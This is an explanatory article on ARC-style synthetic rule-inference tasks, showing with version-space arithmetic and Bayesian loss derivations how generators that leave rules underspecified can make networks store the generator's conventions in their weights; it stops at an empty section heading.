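# Underspecified synthetic training tasks: how models absorb a task's ambiguities instead of inferring its rule

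## Generated rule-inference tasks and where a model can store a rule

Developers train neural networks, including language models, on synthetic (computer-generated) tasks to teach them to infer unfamiliar rules from examples. In a common format, a program applies a hidden rule to a few inputs, and the network sees the inputs and results and must answer a new case. The task is underspecified if the examples fit more than one rule. Even then, only the answer given by the program's rule is marked correct. If the program makes the same choice among possible rules across many tasks, the network can learn that choice as a habit and may later apply it where the examples call for something else.

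### The task format

The best-known tasks of this kind are the grid puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) gives an easy example. Each input is a grid with a few coloured cells. In the output, every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells along its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay the same. The solver sees three such pairs of grids and a new input without its output, but is not given the rule in words.

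The whole puzzle is a *task*. Each worked pair is a *demonstration*, the new input is the *query*, and the transformation the puzzle's author applied is the *intended rule*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task has at least two demonstrations, with a median of three, and one or more queries. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values. The solver has two attempts at each query. An attempt must match the correct grid exactly, so a solver that draws all the yellow corners correctly but misplaces one orange cell gets no credit for that attempt.

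The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, a grasp of objects, simple spatial relations and small-number arithmetic that children acquire before about the age of four. They require no language or specialised facts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) estimates that people take about 30 seconds over a task from the first version of the corpus and about 300 seconds over one from the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The largest models now do very well on both. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. Models that must run on modest hardware still fail many of the puzzles. The best run in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) scored 56.67% on ARC-AGI-2 under the contest's limits of four graphics cards and twelve hours.

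Exact-match scoring establishes whether an answer is right, but not how the solver reached it. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that a high score may mean either that a model has learned a rule it can use elsewhere or that it has fitted patterns specific to its training data. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell sharply when only the scale of the grids changed and the rule stayed the same.

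### What a generator does

People wrote every task in ARC. The first version has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden ones. That is little material for training a neural network, and Nguyen and Trinh note that the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 all trained on generated tasks as well. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, used 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies. For *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 programs by hand and had a language model recombine them into 200,000 new problems.

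One reason to generate tasks is to avoid designing them by hand. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) introduces a generator for this purpose, which builds each task from an arrangement of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action on the selected ones. Another reason is that researchers struggle to tell from a fixed set of puzzles whether a model generalises or has memorised the puzzles, whereas a generator can supply new ones with the same rule.

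A *generator* is a program that produces tasks by sampling inputs and applying a rule to them. Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026) released 461 generators in *ARC-TGI*, each with three functions. The first draws a random input grid, varying features the rule does not depend on, such as the position of objects. The second applies the rule deterministically. The third calls the other two repeatedly and assembles the results into demonstrations and a query. If the set fails a condition set by the programmer, the third function discards it and draws again.

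The last step is easy to neglect. For the puzzle with the yellow corners and orange sides, the first function would scatter coloured cells over a grid and the second would decorate them. If the third simply took the first four pairs it received, the demonstrations would sometimes contain only red cells while the query contained a blue one. The program would still produce the correct answer, with orange sides, but no solver could infer it from the examples. A simple condition removes this case: every colour in the query must also appear in the demonstrations. Lehmann and colleagues build such conditions into their third function because they argue that sampling each pair independently can leave a task ambiguous.

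Many generators sample each pair independently. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 original ARC training tasks, a collection known as RE-ARC. Each call returns a single pair, and whoever builds a task from the collection decides how many pairs to draw and whether to check them against each other. To write a generator for an existing puzzle, a programmer must first decide what its rule is, and Hodel concedes that the true rule of an ARC task "is not well-defined". He aimed for generated examples that most people who had seen only the original puzzle could solve within three guesses, without guaranteeing it. The code contains the rule the programmer chose, but whether the demonstrations reveal that rule depends on which pairs are drawn.

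*ARC-GEN* (2025) observes that a generator is usually easier to write than a program that solves the puzzle, since the programmer can draw the finished output and then mask parts of it to obtain the input. The output may then contain details that can't be computed from the input. Hodel guards against this with a separate solving program for each task, so users can discard any pair whose output the program fails to reproduce. Li and colleagues instead produce the rule first, as a deterministic function, and then the program that samples its inputs. Both precautions ensure that some rule connects the inputs with the outputs, but not that the three or four pairs shown are enough to identify it.

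### Weights and context

Nishat and colleagues illustrate ARC-TGI with a generator that joins separate horizontal segments into a stack. The number, length and colour of the segments vary from grid to grid. The direction in which they join is constant within a task but can change between tasks, so a model has to infer it from each task's demonstrations rather than reuse it from earlier tasks.

This is the difference between two places from which an answer can come. The *weights* are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The *context* is the material that the model receives at the moment of answering, which in these tasks means the demonstrations and the query. For a model that outputs the answer grid directly, the definition that Li and colleagues give amounts to a conditional probability,

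p(y | D, x; θ),

where D stands for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for the answer and θ for the weights. Training adjusts θ to minimise −log p(y | D, x; θ) for the correct y, averaged over a large collection of tasks.

The answer may depend on D, on θ, or on both. The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is equally low whichever source supplied the information. If the generator varies the direction of stacking, no fixed preference in θ can be right in every task, and the loss falls further when the model uses D. If the direction is always the same, a model that stores it in θ does just as well as one that looks it up in the demonstrations. The stored direction also works on tasks whose demonstrations don't show the direction, where looking it up is impossible.

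*In-context inference* is working out the rule from the demonstrations, with the weights unchanged. The *learned prior* is the preference among rules that the weights contain before the model sees any demonstrations. Developers who train on ARC-style tasks mainly want in-context inference. Cole and Osman argue that a solver with supposedly good features fixed in its weights will make wrong assumptions and miss relevant details, and that training should instead teach a process for learning from new examples. They contrast ARC with Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark on which a model sees a few labelled pictures and must classify others. Earlier research had found that models could score well on Mini-ImageNet by reusing general visual features from training, while learning little from the new pictures. Each ARC task has a different rule, which was meant to prevent this.

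The weights still have to store some knowledge. Cole and Osman themselves say that long training on ARC-style riddles gives a model useful priors, such as a preference for simpler transformations, a tendency to test a hypothesis against the other examples, and the knowledge that grids come in input-output pairs. These hold across all tasks, so storing them does no harm and saves effort. The problem arises when the weights also fix something that should vary from task to task, like the direction of the stack.

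A correct answer on an ordinary task does not show which has happened. If a model writes a program for the rule, running it on the demonstrations gives a partial check, but Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the sampled programs that reproduced every demonstration were wrong on the query. A model that outputs the grid directly produces no explicit rule to run.

*Test-time training* deliberately moves information from the context into the weights. Before a model solves a task, this technique temporarily updates the model's weights on the task's demonstrations, typically by treating each one in turn as a practice query. The system restores the original weights after the model answers, as *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes.

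In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used test-time training to raise a small language model's score about sixfold on a sample of 80 ARC tasks. The score dropped by 38% when they trained on isolated input-output pairs instead of keeping the other demonstrations in the model's context. Test-time training might also correct a bad tendency from earlier training, but only if the demonstrations contradict it.

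### The claim about underspecified riddles

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman competed in the ARC contests as part of the team MindsAI. Their model was LongT5, a language model designed for long inputs, whose encoder lets every part of a task influence every other part. They wrote each task as a single line of text, with digits for colours, and trained the model to output the answer grid. The training data combined language and programming exercises, public ARC tasks, and tasks from many generators. The generated tasks involved counting, repairing broken symmetries, and cellular automata (grids that evolve by simple local rules), among other things. For some generated tasks, the model also had to name the functions the generator had composed to make the rule.

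At test time, Cole and Osman tuned all the model's weights on each task's demonstrations, which they multiplied by recolouring, rotating, flipping and reordering them. They then had the model answer several rotated or flipped versions of the task and took a vote among its answers. On the private test set of the first ARC version, the fully trained model scored 5% with neither technique, 13% with voting alone and 39% with both. A more heavily optimised version reached 58%, the highest score on that set in 2024.

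They make this claim in a few sentences of their June 2025 account of the generators. If a riddle's examples leave part of the transformation underspecified, they write, the model "may inadvertently learn to encode these ambiguities directly into its weights" instead of inferring the missing part from context. They think this leads to unwanted bias and reliance on memorisation. They therefore chose to "err on the side of overspecification" by supplying more evidence for the intended rule than a solver strictly needs.

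They present this as an observation and report no experiment that isolates it. They compare model sizes, amounts of training and test-time techniques, but they do not compare a model trained on riddles with gaps to one trained on the same riddles with the gaps filled. The appendix on training data lists datasets and generators, and includes details such as the practice of loading roughly 500,000 examples at a time. It does not identify which riddles were over-specified or by how much, and it gives no example of an ambiguity that the model absorbed.

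The contest scores cannot replace the missing comparison, because they reflect the whole recipe, and its training data was mixed on this point. In early 2024 the team added data from RE-ARC, whose generators do nothing to ensure that a few example pairs determine the rule, and reported that performance improved. RE-ARC also added much more variety, so the improvement is little evidence against the claim. Test-time tuning makes the scores even harder to interpret, because it changes the weights before the model answers and could hide a habit left by earlier training.

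The remaining support for the claim is the judgement of two practitioners with long experience of generated riddles, and a plausible mechanism, since the training loss does not penalise a model for storing a choice that the generator always makes. This is enough to take the claim seriously, but it does not establish how strong the effect is, how consistent a generator must be to produce it, or whether extra demonstrations prevent it. Evidence on those points has to come from other experiments, on grid puzzles and in program synthesis, logic, language and reinforcement learning.

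## How a set of examples can leave its rule open

Cole and Osman gave no example of a riddle that leaves part of its transformation open, but ARC contains one. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) shows a task in which blue lines extend across the grid and turn some red rectangles blue. The three demonstrations show what happens when a line goes through a rectangle, but not what happens when a line only touches one, as it does in the query.

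Hu and colleagues applied test-time training and voting, much as Cole and Osman did, to a small vision network. They submitted the network's two most common answers as its two attempts. The first left the touched rectangle red, and the second turned it blue. Each answer correctly follows a different sensible rule that fits all three demonstrations.

### The rules that remain

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, worked with the whole set of rules consistent with the examples seen so far, which he called the *version space*. His algorithm kept a compact description of this set and removed the rules that conflicted with each new example. In the notation used above for demonstrations, the version space is

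V(D) = { h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ) in D },

where H is the class of rules under consideration. The demonstrations identify the intended rule within H if no other rule in H remains. A *competing rule* fits all the demonstrations but differs from the intended rule on some input, and a task is underspecified if at least one plausible competing rule remains. A *discriminating example* is an input on which the two rules give different outputs. In the line task, a fourth demonstration with a touched rectangle would be one, and it would remove one of the two rules whichever way it came out.

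### Why identification needs a class of competitors

If H has no limits, demonstrations can identify the intended rule only by listing every possible input, which leaves the solver nothing to infer. Otherwise, another rule could match the intended one everywhere except on a single grid missing from the demonstrations, which it turns entirely black. This rule is absurd, but it fits every demonstration. A similar rule exists for every other missing grid, and a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible fillings.

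*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calculates how the number of examples that is enough to learn a rule depends on the class of possible rules. Suppose each input has 30 yes-or-no features, and the goal is to be 99% sure of finding a rule that errs on at most 5% of inputs. If the rule must be a conjunction, such as "red and large and not at the edge", 752 random examples are enough. If it may be any function of the 30 features, the same calculation gives about 14.9 billion examples, which is more than the roughly 1.07 billion different inputs that exist.

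For ARC, the nearest thing to a stated class is the list of core knowledge in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet deliberately leaves the set of possible tasks undefined, so nobody can list all the competing rules. The list of core knowledge rules out the absurd black-grid rule but allows both crossing and touching, since both are ordinary ideas about lines and shapes. Preferring simpler rules doesn't settle the matter either, because "crosses" and "touches" are about equally simple, and Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well.

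The form in which the solver receives the grid also affects which competing rules are plausible. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) analyses a task in which the solver must work out the thickness of a border. A geometric rule and an arithmetic rule both give the right thickness in all five demonstrations. The arithmetic rule takes the larger of the width of a gap and the difference between two colour codes, and on the query it makes the border one cell too thick. A person who sees coloured squares is unlikely to subtract one colour from another, but a language model that receives the colours as digits might. Checking the arithmetic rule against the demonstrations cannot reveal the error, and the paper concludes that the solver needs a prior preference among families of rules.

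### How often random demonstrations leave the question open

Once the competitors are fixed, the chance that one of them survives is easy to calculate. Suppose a generator scatters lines and rectangles at random, and its code recolours only the rectangles that a line crosses. The competing rule also recolours those that a line touches. Let d be the fraction of sampled grids on which the two rules give different outputs. A random demonstration fails to separate them with probability 1 − d, so the competing rule survives n independent demonstrations with probability

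(1 − d)ⁿ.

If 10% of the grids contain a touched rectangle, the competing rule fits all five demonstrations with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The query is another random grid, so it has a 10% chance of containing a touched rectangle. In about 6% of all tasks, then, both rules fit the demonstrations but give different answers to the query. These are more than half of the tasks whose query contains a touched rectangle. The table gives the same calculation for rarer and more common differences.

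| Grids on which the rules differ | Open after 3 demonstrations | Open after 5 demonstrations | Open after 5, and the query depends on it | Demonstrations needed to leave under 1% of tasks open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 1.0% | 459 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 5.9% | 44 |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 5.9% | 17 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 1.6% | 7 |

Excluding a rule that only occasionally differs from the intended one takes many random demonstrations. If the two rules differ on 10% of inputs, it takes 44 demonstrations to leave fewer than 1% of tasks open, while ARC tasks have a median of three. Deliberately including in each task one example where the rules differ always excludes the competing rule, but the programmer has to think of that rule first, which random sampling doesn't require.

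Most tasks have many competitors. If the k-th one differs from the intended rule on a fraction dₖ of the grids, the expected number of survivors is the sum

Σₖ (1 − dₖ)ⁿ.

This holds even when one grid rules out several competitors at once, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. With 20 competitors that each differ on 10% of grids, about 12 survive five demonstrations on average. The expected number of survivors is also an upper limit on the probability that any competitor survives. With 20 competitors, it takes 73 random demonstrations to bring that limit below 1%. That is only 29 more than for one competitor, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors.

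The textbook's figure of 752 examples comes from the same reasoning. If a rule counts as wrong when it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that any wrong rule in H fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Keeping this chance below δ takes at most (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that err on less than ε of inputs. These rules err on the rare cases in the table's first row, which almost always stay open and matter only when a query contains one.

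All these figures assume that the demonstrations and the query are drawn independently from the same distribution. Generators often break this assumption. In the example from Nishat and colleagues, the stacking direction stays constant within each task. Suppose touching were fixed in the same way, so that it occurred in every grid of 10% of the tasks and in no grid of the others. Touched rectangles would be as common as before, but whenever a query contained one, the demonstrations would too. If the generator instead put touched rectangles only in queries, no number of demonstrations would help. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that its own guarantee likewise fails if an adversary picks examples that do not discriminate.

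### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps exist because the demonstrations never vary a feature. In one ARC task, every demonstration is a 3-by-3 grid with one grey cell in each row, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, use this task to show how widely a rule can be generalised. Hodel's RE-ARC generator allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and picks the colour by the region that contains the differently coloured cell. A rule that counts cells from the left edge fits the original grids equally well but gives different answers on wider ones, so a solver cannot tell from the three-cell-wide demonstrations which rule is intended.

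Other gaps arise when two features always vary together. If the largest object in every demonstration is also the only red one, "move the largest object" and "move the red object" give identical outputs. Extra demonstrations from the same source don't help, because the two rules never disagree on them (d is zero). The border task is a natural case, since its two rules used different features, gap widths and colour codes, and happened to agree five times.

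*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests rule induction with text games, sets out conditions that prevent such confusions. In one type of rule, two attributes of a character each contribute a number, and the result is their sum, f(v₁, v₂) = φ₁(v₁) + φ₂(v₂). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a ranger paired with a prophet gives 5 and a knight paired with a berserker gives 7. The result for a ranger with a berserker could then be anything, because adding some amount to the ranger's contribution and subtracting it from the prophet's changes that result without changing the two known ones. A third demonstration, in which a knight with a prophet gives 4, connects the two pairs and fixes the answer at 5 + 7 − 4 = 8.

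If one attribute sets an object's size and the other sets its colour, the demonstrations must include pairs that change one attribute and keep the other fixed. Otherwise, a table listing a separate result for each combination fits them equally well. The same holds for grids in which an object's shape and position both affect the output.

A third source of gaps is a case that appears only in the query, like the touched rectangle. The generator in *ConceptARC at Scale* guards against this with the same kind of condition as ARC-TGI, but only where a task's program includes it, so the condition reduces only the ambiguities its programmers already know about.

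Programmers may overlook the remaining gaps, because the code settles them without anyone deciding. Suppose the rule is to keep the largest object, and two objects have the same size. A program that uses Python's built-in `max` returns whichever comes first in its list, so the order in which the code scanned the grid becomes part of the rule, and the output doesn't show that this was an accident. Programmers can also keep such cases out of the data, as Hodel did with some edge cases in RE-ARC to keep the code simpler or faster. Omitting ties does no harm to the generated tasks, and it prevents answers that depend on scanning order from entering the training data as correct.

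### When a gap changes the answer

A query has a determined answer if every rule in the version space gives the same output for it, even if the rules disagree elsewhere. In the example with five demonstrations, the demonstrations leave the question of touching open in 59% of tasks. In 53% of tasks, the question is open but the query contains no touched rectangle, so both rules produce the same grid and the scorer accepts it. In the other 6%, the scorer rejects one of two answers that fit the demonstrations equally well.

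The ARC contests allow for some ambiguity by permitting more than one attempt. In 2019 Chollet permitted three attempts at each query, partly because a task "may be slightly ambiguous". When announcing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) explained that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and take two guesses to resolve, and that a second attempt also catches unintended ambiguity. Two attempts cover both answers to one open yes-or-no question, so the network of Hu and colleagues could submit both readings of the line task. Two unrelated questions of this kind leave four possible grids, and two attempts cover only half of them. Training on generated tasks normally allows no second attempt, so a model can learn to default to a guess that keeps matching the generator's rule.

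The distinction between a rule and a single answer also explains an apparent disagreement. Hu and colleagues describe most ARC tasks as unambiguous, while Beger, Yi and Mitchell call ARC tasks generally underspecified. Hu and colleagues want only the output for one query, and the plausible rules give the same output for most queries. Beger and colleagues show a model the usual demonstrations, then ask it to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, repair faulty pairs, invent a valid pair, and reconstruct an input from an output. These tests can involve grids for which rules that fit the demonstrations give different outputs, so Beger and colleagues concede that a pair they label invalid may be valid under another such rule. An ambiguity that doesn't affect the original query may therefore cause problems when someone applies the rule to other grids.

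### Widening the original range or copying it

How often these gaps occur depends on how a generator samples its grids, and the two complete sets of generators for the original ARC training tasks take opposite approaches. One puzzle shows three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, on a cyan 15 by 15 grid. In the output, each rectangle has a green border and any hole is yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. *ARC-GEN*, by Michael Moffitt of Google, keeps three pink rectangles on a cyan grid of the original size by default.

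Hodel's policy was to sample every value that the rule did not fix, from as wide a range as was reasonable. He also sampled features separately when neither logically depended on the other. Separate sampling breaks up coincidences, and a wide range adds variation that the original demonstrations lacked. But with a wide range, the programmer must also decide how the rule extends to new grids. The original puzzle does not show whether a blue rectangle would also get a green border, or what happens to a border at the edge of the grid.

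Moffitt avoids many of these decisions by staying close to the original examples. His code for the rectangle puzzle never places a rectangle against the edge, and it draws again if two rectangles come too close together. But a generator that copies the original examples may cover less than they do. Moffitt calls this under-specification, although he means a narrow generator rather than a task with several possible rules. If the generator drew only solid rectangles, no output would contain yellow, and a program that added green borders and ignored holes would pass every test. To guard against this, each ARC-GEN generator includes settings that reproduce all the original pairs exactly.

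Moffitt compared the ARC-GEN and RE-ARC generators by running Li and colleagues' hand-written programs, which cover about a quarter of the puzzles, on examples from both. The programs' success rate was 100% on ARC-GEN's examples and 3.7% on RE-ARC's. Some of the failures may be due to bugs or fixed grid sizes rather than different interpretations of a puzzle. Still, programmers who started from the same puzzles wrote rules that agreed on examples close to the originals but rarely across the wider range.

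Beger and colleagues found a similar drop in five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On examples close to the originals, the models passed all five tests, including the one that requires a program, on 21% to 58% of the tasks. When the examples came from RE-ARC, success on the program test alone fell to about 3%. That test checks each program on many grids, so a program that differs from the intended rule on only a few of them is still likely to fail. By the survival formula, a program that errs on 10% of grids has only a 0.5% chance of getting 50 random grids right. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because the examples do not contain the information needed to tell the possible rules apart.

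In the formula, copying keeps d at zero for many competing rules. If every rectangle is pink, "border the pink rectangles" and "border all the rectangles" always give the same result, so the demonstrations can't show which rule is meant, but no query depends on it. Widening the range raises d, and at first this creates queries that the demonstrations cannot settle. The share of tasks with such a query is d(1 − d)ⁿ, which peaks when d is 1/(n + 1). With three demonstrations, the share peaks at about 10.5%, when a quarter of the grids show the difference. If half the grids show it, the share falls to about 6%. A moderately varied generator can therefore produce more unanswerable queries than a narrow or very varied one.

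The number of pairs matters as much as their variety. To train their network, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 extra pairs from RE-ARC for each training task. A competing rule that differs from the intended one on only 1% of grids has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of fitting all 1,000. The network learned each task from all its pairs, with a label identifying the task, so it never had to infer a training rule from a handful of demonstrations. If a developer instead splits the same generator's output into tasks with three demonstrations each, the competing rule fits all three demonstrations in 97% of the tasks.

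## How the generator's unstated choices become a bias in the weights

When the demonstrations fit more than one rule, the network must still predict a grid. If the generator uses one of those rules more often than the others, the network can lower its training loss by storing that frequency in its weights.

### The best possible prediction

Suppose the same demonstrations D and query x turn up in many training tasks, but the correct answer varies because the generator applied different rules. The network receives identical input each time, so it has to give the same probabilities each time. Let P(y | D, x) be the share of these tasks in which y is correct, and q(y) the probability that the network assigns to y. The average loss is

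−Σ P(y | D, x) log q(y) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The entropy H(P) measures how much the correct answers vary, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ q) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals P. To reach the lowest possible loss, then, the network has to reproduce the generator's own frequencies. Exact repeats are rare with grids, but a network that treats similar tasks alike faces the same averaging.

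*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this result for networks trained on a stream of sampled tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states it for demonstrations followed by a query.

Bayes' rule gives the value of P(y | D, x). Let π(h) be the share of tasks in which the generator applies rule h. Assume that every rule is deterministic and that the generator draws its inputs in the same way whichever rule it is about to apply. A rule that contradicts a demonstration cannot have produced D, so its weight drops to zero. Each rule that fits would have produced exactly the outputs shown, so the demonstrations do not favour any of these rules over the others. With V(D) again standing for the rules that fit all the demonstrations,

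P(y | D, x) = Σ{π(h) : h ∈ V(D), h(x) = y} / Σ{π(h) : h ∈ V(D)}.

The numerator adds up the frequencies of the surviving rules that output y, and the denominator adds up the frequencies of all survivors.

In this formula, a single example that distinguishes between rules can overturn a very strong preference. A rule that the generator uses in 1% of tasks receives all the weight once the demonstrations have ruled out the others. But demonstrations that fit all the remaining rules don't change their relative weights, however many there are. If one rule is four times as common as another before the demonstrations, it is still four times as likely after three hundred that fit both, so the best answer still depends on the learned prior.

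Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people continue it with 5, although t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 fits the same four numbers and gives 29. Since both rules fit, the preference for 5 must come from something other than the four numbers. In a trained network, it comes from the training tasks. Researchers call the result *amortised* Bayesian inference because training does the heavy computation in advance, and the network then approximates Bayes' rule without any change to its weights.

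### An 80/20 mix of rules

In the puzzle where blue lines turn red rectangles blue, suppose that lines recolour only the rectangles they cross in 80% of the generator's tasks, and also those they touch in the other 20%. When the query contains a touched rectangle but no demonstration does, the best prediction gives the crossing answer a probability of 80% and the touching answer 20%.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reaches these numbers when opposite corrections balance. Let p be the network's probability for the crossing answer. Each task in which crossing is correct pushes p up in proportion to 1 − p, and each task in which touching is correct pushes it down in proportion to p. The corrections cancel when 0.8(1 − p) = 0.2p, which gives p = 0.8.

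The average loss at that point is 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2), or 0.72 bits. A larger network cannot do better, because the task does not contain the answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly splits squared error into the model's distance from the ideal predictor, which better training can reduce, and uncertainty about the task, which shrinks only as the context grows.

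If later open tasks are split evenly between the two rules, the same 80/20 prediction has an average loss of 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even prediction. The table extends the calculation to other mixes.

| Training tasks with the crossing rule | Loss on open tasks in training (bits) | Loss on an even split of rules (bits) | Loss if every task uses touching (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
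| 80% | 0.72 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 2.20 | 4.32 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | no limit |

When a developer makes a generator treat touched rectangles more consistently, the training loss falls, but the bias grows stronger and the potential loss elsewhere rises. In the last row, no task ever pushes p down, so p approaches 1 and the training loss approaches zero. Held-out tasks from the same generator share the convention, so they don't reveal the bias either.

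Even a mixed generator gives only a weak signal. If 10% of grids contain a touched rectangle and each task has five demonstrations, the open question affects the answer in about 6% of tasks. The unavoidable loss of 0.72 bits on each of those tasks adds about 0.04 bits to the average loss per task, which is easy to overlook among the network's other errors.

Exact-match scoring hides the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. A model that outputs its most probable grid will give the crossing answer every time, and will be right on 80% of open tasks in training and 50% in a set split evenly between the two answers. If a second attempt is allowed, a model trained on the 80/20 mix can also submit the touching answer, whereas a model trained on only one convention has seen no examples that support ranking that answer second.

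The last row has a further complication if the generator never uses the touching rule, because π(touching) is then zero. A later demonstration in which a touched rectangle turns blue would contradict every rule with nonzero weight, and the formula would become zero divided by zero. The theory does not determine what a network does in that case.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a prompt can always steer an ideal predictor to a single task that had some probability in training, but that a substantially new task may require changing the weights. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with each coin's chance of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A tuned prefix could make the networks predict optimally for one coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. No prefix could do so for an equal mixture of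 two coins, with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, because this required a new prior over the two coins, which retraining the weights could provide. By analogy, demonstrations can show a model which rule applies to a task, but they may not restore an even preference among answers to the questions they leave open.

### Grids that give away the rule

The formula assumed that the choice of rule does not affect the inputs. Many generators break this assumption, because programmers write a separate input sampler for each rule and design it to exercise that rule. To allow for this, replace π(h) in the formula with

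π(h) · p(x | h) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ | h),

where p(x | h) is the probability that the generator draws the grid x when it is going to apply rule h.

Suppose that tasks with the touching rule contain a touched rectangle in 40% of their grids, and tasks with the crossing rule in only 10%. Three demonstrations without a touched rectangle lower the probability of the touching rule from 20% to about 7%, because its generator would probably have produced one by then. A touched rectangle in the query raises the probability to about 23%. The best estimate of the probability has changed twice, although no demonstration has shown what happens to a touched rectangle.

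In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in networks that learn from synthetic tables to predict labels. They prove that mixing two generators makes the inputs informative about the rule unless the generators have the same distribution of inputs or the same distribution of rules. Merged collections of ARC generators will rarely meet either condition.

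Kobialka and colleagues also trained a network, TabICL, on a small artificial family of tasks whose exact answers they could calculate. Given two labelled examples, its predictions followed the calculation that treats the query as evidence about the task. They trained another copy with each query's label taken from a second task, drawn afresh according to each task's probability given the labelled examples. The query then gave no information about the task that produced its label, and this copy's predictions followed the calculation that does not treat the query as evidence.

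For typical queries, the difference between the two calculations vanishes as examples accumulate and identify the task, but ARC tasks seldom have more than a few demonstrations. A more lasting problem arises if the real process lies outside the training family. The ideal predictor may then favour a rule because it explains the inputs well, even though it predicts the labels badly, and the resulting error has no upper limit. Kobialka and colleagues do not know whether this helps or harms networks used in practice. For grid puzzles, this effect means the look of a grid can act as another unstated convention. In the extreme case, the model can identify the rule from the query alone, without the demonstrations.

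### When a stored preference helps

Some researchers use this mechanism on purpose. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced *prior-data fitted networks*, which learn only from synthetic datasets and then make predictions for real ones in a single pass. In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain that designers state their assumptions through the generator. A designer who believes that a relationship is linear or that some values are missing includes datasets with those properties. The best-known network of this kind, TabPFN, predicts a missing column in a table. Müller and colleagues report that on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it achieved better results in five seconds than any competing method after four hours of tuning.

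A stored preference helps when the frequencies in training match those in the tasks the model meets later. A mismatch raises the expected loss by the divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is 0.32 bits in the example of the 80/20 mix and the even split. Cole and Osman credit long training on ARC-style riddles with producing a preference for simple transformations. This preference probably matches the later tasks, because the people who write puzzles share it.

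The handling of a touched rectangle is less likely to carry over. It may depend on whether a programmer wrote "<" or "≤", and someone writing another puzzle has no reason to make the same choice. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a comparable defect in networks that estimate treatment effects. Their synthetic training datasets imply a prior for the quantity being estimated, and if that prior differs from the real process, it systematically distorts the estimates.

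Each noisy observation carries a little evidence, so a mistaken prior is gradually corrected, and Müller and colleagues expect the prior to matter less as datasets grow. In a deterministic puzzle, however, a demonstration either refutes a rule or leaves its weight relative to the other surviving rules unchanged. Cole and Osman discuss a riddle whose answer is the colour of the line that does not intersect the others. A solver may first guess the colour of the thinnest line, because the first few examples happen to fit. The solver can drop this guess after noticing a later example that contradicts it, but if no example does, the initial preference determines the answer.

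The derivation therefore supports only part of Cole and Osman's claim about underspecified riddles. It predicts that a model will absorb the generator's choices and apply them wherever the demonstrations leave the rule ambiguous, but not that an ideal model will ignore demonstrations that identify the rule, unless training gave the correct rule no weight. Any wider reliance on memorisation must come from the ways real networks differ from the ideal.

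### How closely trained networks follow the formula

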